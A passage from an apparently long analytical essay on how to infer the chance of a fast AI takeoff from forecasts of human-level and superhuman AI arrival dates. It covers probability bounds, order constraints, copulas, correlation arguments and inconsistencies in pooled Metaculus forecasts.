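The "<" in P(H < t − g) matters when a forecast gives a nonzero probability to particular dates, as forecasts in whole years do. Influential papers by Williamson and Downs in 1990 and Fan and Park in 2010 used "≤" instead. Zhang and Richardson show that this leaves the upper bound unchanged but can make the lower bound too low. In their medical example, the chance of the largest possible fall in a three-level outcome must lie between 20% and 50%, but the older formula gives a lower bound of zero. In the four-date example, the older formula also reduces the lower bound for a fast takeoff from 25% to zero, because the 25% chance that H is exactly 2028 cancels the 25% chance that S has arrived by 2030.

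When both dates are continuous, there may be no joint forecast that reaches the Makarov lower bound. Suppose H is equally likely to fall at any time in 2030, and S at any time in 2032. The lower bound on the probability of a gap of two years or less is zero, but no joint forecast reaches it, because the mean gap is two years and the gaps can't all be longer than their mean. A joint forecast can still get arbitrarily close to zero by making almost every gap slightly longer than two years and a few much shorter. Zhang and Richardson prove that some joint forecast always reaches the bound if at least one of the dates has a discrete distribution. The distinction between reaching the bound and approaching it hardly matters in practice, because nobody's forecast is precise enough to distinguish a gap of two years from one of two years and a day.

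A more serious risk is combining bounds for different gap lengths. Each bound applies to a single value of g, and the joint forecast that reaches it may differ from one value to the next. If S can't come before H, the lowest possible chances in the four-date example are 25% for a gap of two years or less, 50% for six years or less, 75% for 15 years or less, and 100% for 32 years or less. Treating these figures as one forecast would imply equally likely gaps of 2, 6, 15 and 32 years. The mean gap would then be 13.75 years, but the marginals require a mean of eight, so no joint forecast with these marginals can have this distribution.

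### Requiring the superhuman date to come second

The Makarov bounds allow every pairing of dates from the two forecasts, including those in which superhuman AI arrives before human-level AI. If the definitions rule that out, a reader can add the constraint that S is never earlier than H.

Some pairs of marginal forecasts can't satisfy the constraint that S never comes before H. A valid pairing exists exactly when the forecasts pass the earlier check, that human-level AI must be at least as likely as superhuman AI to have arrived by any given date. In that case, matching each percentile of H's distribution with the same percentile of S's never puts S before H. Arnold, Molchanov and Ziegel (2019), in *Bivariate distributions with ordered marginals*, describe every joint distribution that satisfies the constraint. If the two marginals are identical, for example, the only such distribution has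 a gap of zero in every future.

Their analysis also rules out the common shortcut of drawing H at random from one forecast, drawing S separately from the other, and subtracting to get a distribution for G. This treats the dates as independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, but Arnold and colleagues point out that two quantities that must come in order can't in general be independent if their ranges overlap. Independent draws from the four-date example put S before H three times in 16. Discarding those draws doesn't help, because the rest no longer match the forecasts. H would be 2045 in two of the remaining 13 combinations, or 15%, although the forecaster said 25%. Ruiz and Madrid Padilla warn of a similar confusion in medicine, where comparing a random treated patient with a different, untreated one doesn't show how often treatment helps a given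 person.

Kim showed that, for continuous distributions, the order constraint can raise the Makarov lower bound on P(G ≤ g) but leaves the upper bound unchanged. It can therefore raise the minimum probability of a fast takeoff, but it cannot lower the maximum.

The lower bound rises because a reader can now add up several rectangles instead of choosing the best one. If human-level AI arrives after the start of a window of dates no longer than g, and superhuman AI arrives before its end, the order constraint puts both dates inside the window, so the gap is at most g. Two windows that don't overlap therefore describe different futures, and their minimum probabilities can be added. Without the constraint, a future with human-level AI in the later window and superhuman AI in the earlier one would be counted twice.

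In the four-date example, the chance of a gap of 15 years or less (g = 15) is at least 75%. There is at least a 50% chance that both dates fall between 2028 and 2034, because H never arrives before 2028 and S has a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. There is also at least a 25% chance that both fall between 2045 and 2060, because H has a 25% chance of arriving in 2045 or later and S always arrives by 2060. These windows don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The Makarov lower bound is only 50% because it can use just one window.

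### When the constraint helps

Kim uses numerical examples with a known answer to test how much of it the bounds recover. The untreated outcome follows a bell curve. The treatment effect is never negative, averages 1, 5 or 10, and is independent of the untreated outcome. Kim then calculates the bounds from the two marginal distributions alone, with the variance of the untreated outcome set to 1, 10 and 40.

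Both kinds of lower bound get worse as the variance rises, but the Makarov bound gets worse much faster. The constraint therefore adds most when the starting outcome varies a lot, because it then gives more windows a minimum probability above zero. If the starting outcome doesn't vary at all, the marginals give the exact answer and the constraint adds nothing. In the AI case, if a forecaster is certain that H will be 2030, the distribution of her gap is her distribution for S, measured in years after 2030.

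Kim also applied the method to real data on smoking and birth weight from Massachusetts births before and after a cigarette tax rise in January 1993. The order constraint here is the assumption that quitting smoking never makes a mother's baby lighter. For women who quit because of the tax, the Makarov bounds put the median benefit between 0 and 843 grams, and the constraint narrowed this to between 0 and 457 grams. Among women with at least some college education, it narrowed the range from 0–764 grams to 0–299 grams. Kim attributes the tighter result to the smaller distance between these women's two distributions. The lower bound stayed at zero in both groups because the constraint tightens only the upper bound.

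The constraint therefore helps most with takeoff when H is very uncertain and S's distribution lies close behind it. If S is more than two years later than H at every percentile, the lowest possible chance of a fast takeoff is zero even with the constraint, because matching each percentile of H with the same percentile of S satisfies the constraint and makes every gap longer than two years. Many pairs of published forecasts probably meet this condition, since their medians are often several years apart and their later percentiles are even further apart.

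### Finding the exact best and worst cases

Côté and Wang give two matching algorithms that find the exact bounds under the order constraint, including for whole-year forecasts. The algorithms divide each forecast into equally likely dates, then pair each human-level date with a superhuman date, starting with the latest human-level date, which has the fewest possible matches.

Algorithm A gives the highest possible chance of a gap of g years or less. Starting with the latest human-level date and working back, it pairs each one with the latest unused superhuman date that is no more than g years after it. If there is none, it uses the latest unused superhuman date, which would also be too late for any earlier human-level date. With g = 2, it pairs 2045 with 2045, 2034 with 2034, 2030 with 2030, and 2028 with 2060. This is the equal-date pairing, which gives a 75% chance of a fast takeoff.

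Algorithm B gives the lowest possible chance. It pairs each human-level date with the earliest unused superhuman date that is more than g years later. If there is none, it uses the earliest unused superhuman date that isn't before the human-level date. With g = 2, this produces the in-order pairing and a 25% chance. The table shows the result for g = 15.

| H | Unused superhuman dates | More than 15 years later? | Date taken | Gap (years) |
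|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 2030, 2034, 2045, 2060 | None (2060 is exactly 15) | 2045 | 0 |
| 2034 | 2030, 2034, 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | 26 |
| 2030 | 2030, 2034 | None | 2030 | 0 |
| 2028 | 2034 | None | 2034 | 6 |

Three of the four gaps are 15 years or less, so the lowest possible chance is 75%, which matches the result from the two windows. The order constraint rules out pairing 2028 with 2045 and 2030 with 2060, which would make two gaps longer than 15 years. That pairing would leave only 2030 and 2034 as superhuman dates, and both come before the human-level date of 2045, which is still unpaired.

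The next table gives the bounds for several gap lengths.

| Gap of at most | Lowest chance, any pairing | Lowest chance, S never before H | Highest chance, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 years | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 15 years | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 years | 75% | 75% | 100% |

In this example, the constraint matters only for gap lengths from 15 years to just under 17. It doesn't narrow the range for a fast takeoff.

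For forecasts that don't divide into equally likely dates, Côté and Wang split the probability into ever smaller equal pieces and prove that the results approach the exact bounds. They also prove that every value between the bounds is possible, so the marginals and the order constraint give no reason to prefer the middle of the range to either end.

A forecast for an intermediate milestone can narrow the range much more. Côté and Wang extend their algorithms to trials in which some patients receive a partial dose, with an effect between those of no treatment and full treatment. The equivalent here is a milestone that AI can't meet before the human-level one or after the superhuman one. Suppose the forecaster adds that AI will meet such a milestone in 2029, 2032, 2040 or 2050, again with equal probability. Human-level AI in 2045 can then lead only to the intermediate milestone in 2050 and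 superhuman AI in 2060. With those dates taken, 2034 can lead only to 2040 and then 2045, and the same reasoning determines the remaining dates. Only the in-order pairing is possible, so the chance of a fast takeoff is exactly 25%. Real forecasts spread their probability over many overlapping dates and would rarely leave a single pairing, but a third date forecast is often easier to find than a joint one.

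## How arrival dates and gaps may depend on each other

A forecaster who publishes only two date distributions usually leaves a wide range of possible probabilities for a fast takeoff. She can narrow it by adding a view about dependence, but she has to specify which two quantities she means. She may think that later human-level AI means later superhuman AI, which is dependence between H and S, or that it means a longer wait afterwards, which is dependence between H and G. People easily confuse the two because S is H plus G.

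### Two correlations

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). It equals their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations.

Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is 6 years for H and 4 years for G, and she thinks H and G are uncorrelated. H and S still have a correlation of about 0.83, because any delay to human-level AI also delays superhuman AI. Writing Var for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and Cov for the covariance:

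Cov(H, S) = Cov(H, H + G) = Var(H) + Cov(H, G) = 36 + 0 = 36

Var(S) = Var(H) + Var(G) = 36 + 16 = 52, so the standard deviation of S is about 7.2 years

Correlation of H and S = 36 / (6 × 7.2) ≈ 0.83

The next table keeps the same standard deviations for H and G but changes the correlation between them.

| Correlation of H and G | Standard deviation of S | Correlation of H and S |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 6.0 years | 0.78 |
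| 0 | 7.2 years | 0.83 |
| +0.60 | 9.0 years | 0.94 |

The correlation between H and S is high in every row, and with these standard deviations it can't fall below about 0.75. So a forecaster who calls the two dates "strongly correlated" may believe that late arrival lengthens the gap, shortens it, or makes no difference.

### Working out the correlation from a forecast of the gap

If the forecaster also answers a direct gap question, a reader can work out the correlation between H and G. Since S = H + G, expanding the square in the definition of variance gives

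Var(S) = Var(H) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(H, G)

and therefore

Cov(H, G) = [Var(S) − Var(H) − Var(G)] / 2.

With standard deviations of 6 years for H, 4 for G and 9 for S, the covariance of H and G is (81 − 36 − 16) / 2 = 14.5. Dividing by 6 × 4 gives a correlation of about +0.60. If the standard deviation of S is 6 years instead, the covariance is −8 and the correlation is about −0.33.

This calculation distinguishes forecasts A and B from the first section, which give each date the same distribution. In both, the standard deviation is 4.4 years for H and 6.0 years for S. But the standard deviation of G is 2.2 years in A and 6.0 years in B, so the correlation between H and G is +0.62 in A and −0.36 in B.

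A direct forecast of G already includes the overall chance of a fast takeoff. The correlation adds information about how the gap changes with the arrival date. Using a linear approximation in the example above, a correlation of +0.60 means the expected gap is four years longer if human-level AI arrives ten years later. With a correlation of −0.33, the expected gap is about two years shorter.

The calculation requires all three forecasts to come from one person with a coherent view. If the standard deviations are 6 years for H and 4 years for G, the standard deviation of S has to lie between 2 and 10 years. Taking a standard deviation of 12 years for S from a different forecaster would give a correlation of 1.9, which is impossible. Mismatched forecasts can also give a plausible correlation, so a result in the allowed range doesn't prove that the forecasts come from one coherent view.

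All three forecasts must also use the same milestones and exclude the same futures. A direct question about the gap usually assumes that human-level AI arrives, but a question about the date of superintelligence may not.

Finally, the variances must be finite, and a reader needs to know them quite precisely. A one-year error in the standard deviation of S changes the correlation in this example by about a third, enough to turn a weak positive correlation into a negative one. Published percentiles rarely allow such precision, because the variance depends heavily on the latest dates. It is probably more reliable to ask the forecaster how long a gap she would expect if human-level AI arrived in 2030, and how long if it arrived in 2045, than to use this formula.

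### Joining H and G with a copula

A copula joins two marginal forecasts into a joint forecast without changing either one. It specifies how often each percentile of one forecast occurs with each percentile of the other. The most familiar kind, the Gaussian copula, uses two correlated bell curves. A computer draws a pair of values from them, converts each value to a percentile, and looks up those percentiles in the two forecasts. One draw might combine the 20th percentile of H with the 35th percentile of G.

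Suppose H follows a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 6 years. Suppose also that the gap follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The gap is then never negative and has a long tail of high values. If its mean and standard deviation are both 4 years, its median is 2.8 years and the chance of a fast takeoff is 34%.

That 34% doesn't depend on the copula, because it comes from the marginal forecast for G. But the copula determines how the chance varies with the arrival date:

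| Correlation of H and G | All futures | If H is 2034 | If H is 2040 | If H is 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 34% | 19% | 32% | 49% |
| 0 | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| +0.60 | 34% | 67% | 27% | 5% |

The formula behind the table is

P(G ≤ 2 given H) = Φ[(−0.416 − r × z) / √(1 − r²)].

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which H is later than its mean, so it is −1 for 2034. Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a cumulative probability, and −0.416 is the position of a two-year gap on that curve. The copula's correlation, r, must be somewhat stronger than the correlation between H and G because the lognormal distribution is lopsided. The value of r is −0.40 for the first row and +0.72 for the last.

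Many readers have no direct forecast of the gap and must assume a correlation to get one. Suppose such a reader knows that the mean gap is 4 years and that the standard deviations are 6 years for H and 7.2 for S. Each assumed correlation then requires a different spread for G, which the variance formula gives. If the gap is still lognormal, the results are:

| Assumed correlation of H and G | Standard deviation of G | Overall chance of a fast takeoff |
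|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 6.5 years | 48% |
| 0 | 4.0 years | 34% |
| +0.60 | 1.8 years | 8% |

A positive correlation now makes a fast takeoff much less likely overall. If the gap tends to be longer when arrival is late, G needs to vary only a little to produce the given spread in S, so most gaps stay close to their mean of four years. With a negative correlation, G partly cancels the variation in H, so it has to vary more to produce the same spread, and very short and very long gaps both become more common. The probability of a fast takeoff therefore changes by a factor of six depending on the assumed correlation, and more detail about the mean gap would not show which row is right.

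### Why it's safer to model the gap than the second date

Joining H and S with an ordinary copula can put superhuman AI before human-level AI, though it may seem more natural because published forecasts usually give those two dates. Suppose S follows a bell curve centred on 2044 with a standard deviation of 7.2 years, and a Gaussian copula joins it to H with a correlation of 0.83, the value from the uncorrelated example above. The gap then follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 4 years, and 16% of its probability lies below zero. The model appears to give a 31% chance of a gap of two years or less, but about half of that probability is for negative gaps, which are impossible.

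A Gaussian copula gives some probability to every combination of percentiles unless its correlation is exactly 1 or −1. So if some possible dates for H are later than some possible dates for S, some draws will violate the order constraint. Deleting those draws would change both date forecasts, as with the independent draws in the previous section.

Modelling the human-level date H and the gap G ensures that the superhuman date S never comes before H, whichever copula the modeller uses, as long as the forecast for G includes no negative values. The modeller then has to compare the resulting distribution of S with what the forecaster believes about S. If the two disagree, the forecaster should revisit her forecast of the gap, the correlation or one of the dates.

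### Why early arrival may go with a fast takeoff

Early arrival and a fast takeoff could have the same causes. The more money, time and new ideas each improvement in AI takes, the later human-level AI will arrive and the longer superhuman AI will take to follow. This would make the correlation between H and G positive. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note about when efforts to make AI go well have the most effect, gives this as one of two arguments that later takeoffs will be slower.

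The note's other argument is about feedback loops in which AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Software can improve much faster than factories can expand, and Forethought expects AI to automate the faster loops first. An early takeoff would therefore depend mostly on software, while a late one would be more likely to depend on chip production. Forethought compares scenarios in which AI R&D is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and expects a slower takeoff in each later one.

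The feedback argument seems incomplete. AI that automates research in 2045 could produce chips as well as improve software, and an extra feedback loop shouldn't slow progress. The argument works if late arrival is a sign that the software feedback loop is weak, since a strong one would probably have produced advanced AI sooner, but it then becomes a version of the common-cause argument.

Davidson's model of the transition from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks gives a similar result. His median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ computing operations, and he gave about a 25% chance of a transition lasting less than a year. A median of about 10³¹ operations would have raised that chance to about 40%, and the chance of a transition lasting less than three years from about 50% to 70%. If AGI is easy to develop, AI that can do a fifth of the tasks can't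 be much easier, so the difference in difficulty between the two is smaller. However, Davidson's transition ends at about human level, so this is only indirect evidence about the gap between human-level and superhuman AI.

### Why late arrival may go with a fast takeoff

The opposite argument is that computing power may accumulate while researchers look for the right software. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a talk in which Sandberg and Carl Shulman compared two reasons why human-level AI might not exist yet.

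If hardware is the obstacle, developers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. The first system will use nearly all the computing power its developers can get, leaving little for extra copies. At first, it will improve no faster than hardware does.

If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving after it is powerful enough for human-level AI. When someone makes the missing discovery, there will be a "hardware overhang", meaning far more computing power than one human-level system needs. Developers could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions, and use them to improve AI further. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

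Sandberg argued that software is the obstacle. He pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He thought that new algorithms depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another, so adding researchers would not help much. This argument was more persuasive in 2010 than it is now, because much of AI's progress since then has come from using a larger share of the world's chips for training, which uses up spare computing power.

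Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expect an overhang. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of the company's strategy, Altman argues that early AGI is more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there will be less spare computing power. He also thinks coordination would be easier if AGI came soon, because the few companies that lead the field now might agree to slow down more readily than a larger and more international group would later. OpenAI benefits from building AGI early, which is a reason to examine the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

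Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the AI Futures Model with Lifland, has doubts about the positive correlation in its results. In December 2025 he wrote that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. He also expects the first methods that work to use computing power inefficiently, so AI could presumably make them much more efficient in a short time.

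The model's simulations are a partial answer to Kokotajlo, because computing power grows more slowly in them at later dates. When a user changed a setting to make coding ability harder to improve, the gap from the automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. In a follow-up test, two different changes each delayed the automated coder until about the start of 2040, and both produced a gap of about four years and two months. The gap therefore seems to depend more on when the automated coder arrives than on what delayed it. A late takeoff in the model starts with more computing power but gets less help from further growth. Kokotajlo may still be right if the accumulated stock of computing power matters more than it does in the model.

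Whether a later arrival of human-level AI goes with a longer or shorter gap before superhuman AI depends on the cause of the delay. A chip shortage would delay human-level AI without leaving any computing power unused, and general difficulty in improving AI would probably lengthen the gap as well. A missing idea, or a ban on large training runs that allowed chip production to continue, could delay human-level AI while computing power accumulates, which could shorten the gap. A forecaster who thinks all these delays are possible should weight each by its probability, and the resulting correlation could be positive or negative.

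The correlation between the arrival date of human-level AI (H) and the gap before superhuman AI (G) could also be close to zero even if the two are strongly dependent. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2042 with equal probability, and the gap is one year, six years or one year respectively. Takeoff is fast in the 2028 case because AI is easy to improve, and in the 2042 case because of an overhang. The correlation is exactly zero, but anyone who learned the arrival date would know the gap. A Gaussian copula can't represent this pattern, because it makes the gap tend to rise or fall steadily with the date.

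### Causes and evidence

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that takeoff speed can affect the arrival date in one direction while being evidence for the other. A slow takeoff causes human-level AI to arrive sooner, because AI becomes economically valuable well before it reaches human level, which brings in money and speeds up research.

Suppose an observer knows how capable AI is today but not how much further it has to go. If she expects a slow takeoff, she expects AI to do many impressive things before it reaches human level, such as earning a trillion dollars a year. If AI can't do those things yet, she should think human-level AI is probably far away. If she expects a fast takeoff, their absence is much weaker evidence of a long wait, because AI might do them only just before it reaches human level. A slow takeoff is therefore *evidence* of late arrival. Shlegeris thinks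 this evidence should outweigh the causal effect, so someone who becomes more confident of a fast takeoff should expect human-level AI sooner.

Davidson modeled the transition from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In his model, if the difficulty of AGI stays the same, making this transition two years shorter delays its end by three years, because partly automated research has less time to speed up progress. But he also found that transitions are faster when AGI is easier to develop. Forecasters don't know how difficult AGI will be, so their joint forecasts have to include both effects. The weight of the evidence also depends on what AI can already do, since Shlegeris's argument weakens as AI passes more of the tests that a believer in slow takeoff would expect it to pass first.

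Shlegeris and Davidson both use "takeoff" for a period that begins before human-level AI. Applying their conclusions to G means also assuming that slow progress toward human level is usually followed by slow progress beyond it. This is plausible if the same obstacles remain, but less so if human-level AI can do research that earlier systems could not.

The distinction between causes and evidence also matters for anyone who wants to change the arrival date. Forethought asks what to expect if AI turns out to arrive early, while Altman argues that building it early would help make takeoff slower. Both could be right. If AI arrives early because it is easy to improve, takeoff may well be fast, but a company that brings the date forward by spending more doesn't make AI any easier to improve.

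### How much a simulation supports the positive correlation

In AI Futures Project's simulations from December 2025, early arrival is associated with strong feedback. The group measured feedback with b, the time it takes for AI's speed-up of research to double, divided by the time the previous doubling took. This measure applies to a hypothetical case in which AI has fully automated AI R&D and then improves only its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, while coding ability and computing power stay the same. If b is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The group's earlier AI 2027 model had a b of about 0.7, so a doubling that took ten months would be followed by one that took about seven.

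With Lifland's settings, 17% of all simulations had feedback at least as strong as the AI 2027 model's, compared with 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. By Bayes' rule, simulations with feedback that strong were about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach one that year. Still, most of the simulations that reached one in 2027 had weaker feedback.

Two features of the model produce this difference. First, some settings make automation more useful both before and after the superhuman coder, which brings the coder's arrival date forward and strengthens the later feedback. Second, the model assumes that progress in coding, which largely determines the arrival date, is correlated with progress in research taste, which largely determines b. The 17% and 35% therefore follow from the common-cause argument and the group's guesses about the numbers, and are not independent evidence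 for that argument. Rerunning the simulations without the assumed correlation would show how much of the difference it accounts for.

The length of the gap also depends on more than b. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved, but in the full model, growing computing power and better coding also speed up takeoff. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design and chip production, which are two of Forethought's three feedback loops.

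The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the simulations now include the time needed to train a new system before developers can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The change probably slows takeoff most in the simulations with the strongest feedback, so it may have weakened the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. The forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't reflect Altman's argument that companies may find it easier to agree on a slowdown if AGI comes soon.

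The update also includes a way to change a date forecast while preserving the dependence between date and gap. One of the forecasters, Brendan, expected the automated coder somewhat later than the model did. He gave more weight to simulations in which it arrived late and less to those in which it arrived early, which kept each simulation's arrival date paired with its gap. Suppose 60% of simulations arrive early, with a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, and 40% arrive late, with a 20% chance. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is 38%. If a forecaster reverses the weights, so that 60% arrive late, the overall chance falls to 32%. Moving only the dates and keeping the old forecast for the gap would have left it at 38%.

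## How pooling forecasters can distort the gap: the Metaculus case

Suppose three forecasters are each certain of both dates.

| Forecaster | Human-level AI (H) | Superhuman AI (S) | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2035 | 2060 | 25 years |
| 3 | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2035** | **2051** | **1 year** |

The median dates are 16 years apart, but the median gap is one year, and no forecaster expects a gap close to 16 years. The 16-year figure comes from subtracting the second forecaster's human-level date from the third forecaster's superhuman date. Subtracting the mean dates does give the mean gap, which is nine years.

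A single forecaster who was unsure which of these three futures would happen could produce the same numbers. Here, each forecaster is certain, so the spread comes entirely from disagreement. Readers could work out all three gaps if they knew which answers came from the same person, but crowd forecasting sites usually show only one combined forecast per question.

### What pooling adds

On Metaculus, anyone can submit a probability distribution for a date or a quantity. The site combines these into a "community prediction", which it says is based on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

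The method of combining distributions matters. One option is to average the forecasters' probabilities for each date. For the three forecasters above, this gives each row of the table a one-in-three chance, so the combined forecasts for H, S and G are consistent with each other.

Another option is to take the median of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date. Only one of the three thinks human-level AI will have arrived by 2034, so the median probability for that year is zero. Two think it will have arrived by 2035, so the median jumps to 100%. The pooled forecast therefore gives a 100% probability that H is 2035. The same method gives a 100% probability that S is 2051 and that the gap is one year, which is impossible because those dates are 16 years apart. Pooled forecasts can therefore be inconsistent even when each forecaster's own forecasts are consistent.

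Averaging avoids this only if the same people answer every question and count equally each time. If only the second forecaster answered a question about the gap, the crowd's gap would be 25 years, and if only the other two did, it would be one year. Neither case would change the crowd's two date forecasts. Giving recent answers more weight can have a similar effect, because someone who updates her date forecast but forgets her gap forecast will count for more on the date question than on the gap question.

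Leaving out "never" answers can distort medians as well as means. Suppose three forecasters give human-level and superhuman dates of 2030 and 2032, 2040 and 2042, and 2045 and never. If the pool leaves out "never", the median superhuman date is 2037, three years *before* the median human-level date of 2040. If the pool treats "never" as later than any date, the median superhuman date is 2042, and the two-year difference between the medians matches the median of the forecasters' individual gaps.

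Metaculus deals with this fairly well, since forecasters can put probability beyond the top of a question's scale and that probability still counts towards the median. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12.1% chance that superintelligence would come more than 600 months after weak AGI, the easier of the site's two human-level milestones. But that 12.1% includes both a gap of 60 years and one that never ends. It also pulls the mean far above the median of 29.9 months. The mean would be about eight years even if every gap were as short as the published percentiles allow.

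### The charge of inconsistency

The 2022 Metaculus essay *Will transformative AI come with a bang?* compared four of the site's forecasts. The median date was 2042 for weak AGI and 2057 for general AI, a harder human-level milestone. The median forecasts for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence were 13.5 and 7.15 months on two separate questions.

Adding 13.5 months to 2042 puts superintelligence in about 2043, about 14 years before general AI. But superintelligence, as these questions define it, is much harder to achieve than general AI. The essay calls this ordering a logical inconsistency and compares it to predicting that a person will reach Mars before anyone reaches the stratosphere.

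He suggested three possible explanations. First, people may have taken an "inside view" of one question, reasoning from how AI works, and an "outside view" of another, reasoning from how similar things have gone before. Someone asked about the gap may picture AI rapidly improving itself, while someone asked for a date may think of how often new technology is late. Second, different groups of people may have answered the questions. Third, each person's estimates may have been consistent even though the combined estimates weren't, as in the example of the three certain forecasters.

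The medians alone don't establish an inconsistency, even for one person. Suppose a forecaster thinks these three futures are equally likely:

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap from weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2042 | 2057 | 2060 | 18 years |
| 3 | 2060 | 2061 | 2061 | 1 year |
| **Median** | **2042** | **2057** | **2060** | **1 year** |

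Her medians match the essay's and are about a year apart, and in her forecast superintelligence never comes before general AI. The comparison with Mars would fit a forecaster who put the milestones in the wrong order within a single future, which she doesn't do. But her view is odd and probably few people on Metaculus held it, so a difference in who answered seems a likelier explanation.

The essay also looked at economic forecasts. Metaculus users gave a 70% chance that world output would grow by 30% within a single year at some point in the 15 years after transformative AI. Their median date for output to exceed every earlier year's by 30% was 2098, 56 years after their median of 2042 for weak AGI. The writer took most of the forecasts together as mild evidence against a fast takeoff, but he acknowledged that people who answered the economic questions may not have been thinking about AI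 at all. The 56-year gap also has the same weakness as any other difference between two crowd medians.

Other readers noticed the mismatch too. In a forum discussion, *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, one person couldn't see how weak AGI and general AI could be 11 years apart if superintelligence would follow the first AGI within about ten months. Someone replied that people had already pointed out this inconsistency at least twice. In a later post, *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, the median dates for weak AGI and general AI were about 57 months apart, while the crowd's median for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence was 25.82 months.

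### The same comparison in 2026

The forecasts were closer together by 2026, but the same puzzle remained. A copy of Metaculus dated October 2026 shows these figures:

| Question | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of weak AGI | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| Date of general AI | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 | About 1,900 |
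| Months from weak AGI to superintelligence | 8.45 | 28.1 | 117 | 357 |

Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in early January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI.

As the Metaculus questions are worded, weak AGI is a single system that passes several tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass. One is a fairly basic Turing test, in which judges try to tell from conversation whether they are talking to a machine. General AI has to pass harder tests, which at least some people could pass. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the Metaculus question, these include a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

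The Metaculus question about the gap defines superintelligent AI as AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans, after up to a week of learning. These tasks include top-level sport, cooking and Nobel-level science. For intellectual work, this standard is easier to meet than AI Futures Project's, which requires superintelligence to be far better than the best people, but the Metaculus standard also requires physical skill. The Metaculus gap starts well below expert level and includes progress in robotics, so it measures a longer stretch of development than "takeoff" usually means.

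An AI that good would almost certainly pass the tests for general AI. But the definitions differ slightly. The date questions are about when someone will have "devised, tested, and publicly announced" a system, while the gap question is about when superintelligent AI is created, so a company could build superintelligence in secret before anyone announces general AI. General AI also has to be one unified system, whereas the superintelligence may delegate tasks to specialised systems that it designs. These differences could explain some of the ten months, but are unlikely to explain the 14 years in the 2022 figures.

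The number of forecasters is a bigger concern. Even if all 357 people who answered the gap question also gave a date for weak AGI, four-fifths of the people behind the weak AGI date had no influence on the gap. Some forecasters may also have stopped paying attention. If the copy's date is right, the lower quartile for weak AGI had already passed, so the crowd had put at least a quarter of its probability on past dates. Either many forecasts were out of date, or many forecasters thought a qualifying system already existed.

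### Why the sum of the medians proves nothing

The median arrival date for weak AGI and the median gap add up to January 2030, but superintelligence does not necessarily have a 50% chance of arriving by then. Weak AGI arriving by September 2027 and a gap of at most 28.1 months each have a 50% chance, but the two might never happen together. Superintelligence could also arrive by January 2030 if only one of them happened, for example if weak AGI came in early 2029 and the gap were three months.

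The forecasts would actually contradict each other only if those for weak AGI and the gap together implied that superintelligence was more likely than general AI to arrive by some date. The rule behind the Makarov bounds says that if two events each have a 75% chance, there is at least a 50% chance that both happen. Weak AGI has a 75% chance of arriving by November 2029, and the gap has a 75% chance of being at most 117 months, so superintelligence must have at least a 50% chance of arriving by August 2039. The general AI forecast would contradict this if its median were later than August 2039, but its median is almost nine years earlier.

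Combining the median gap with the upper quartile for weak AGI gives superintelligence at least a 25% chance by March 2032. General AI already has a 50% chance by November 2030, so it passes this test too. A single joint forecast can match every published quartile, as the one below does with four equally likely futures.

| Future | Weak AGI | General AI | Superintelligence | Gap from weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
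| 1 | September 2026 | March 2031 | September 2031 | 60 months |
| 2 | June 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 | 6 months |
| 3 | January 2029 | January 2030 | July 2030 | 18 months |
| 4 | January 2035 | January 2040 | January 2050 | 180 months |

In each column, exactly one value in four falls at or before the published lower quartile, two at or before the median and three at or before the upper quartile. General AI comes before superintelligence in every row. The published figures are therefore compatible with a consistent crowd, but they can't establish that the crowd is consistent, because the full curves contain more detail than three percentiles.

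### How likely is superintelligence by November 2030?

If the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, the published figures are enough for a rough answer. The calculation needs complete curves, so it has to interpolate between the quartiles.

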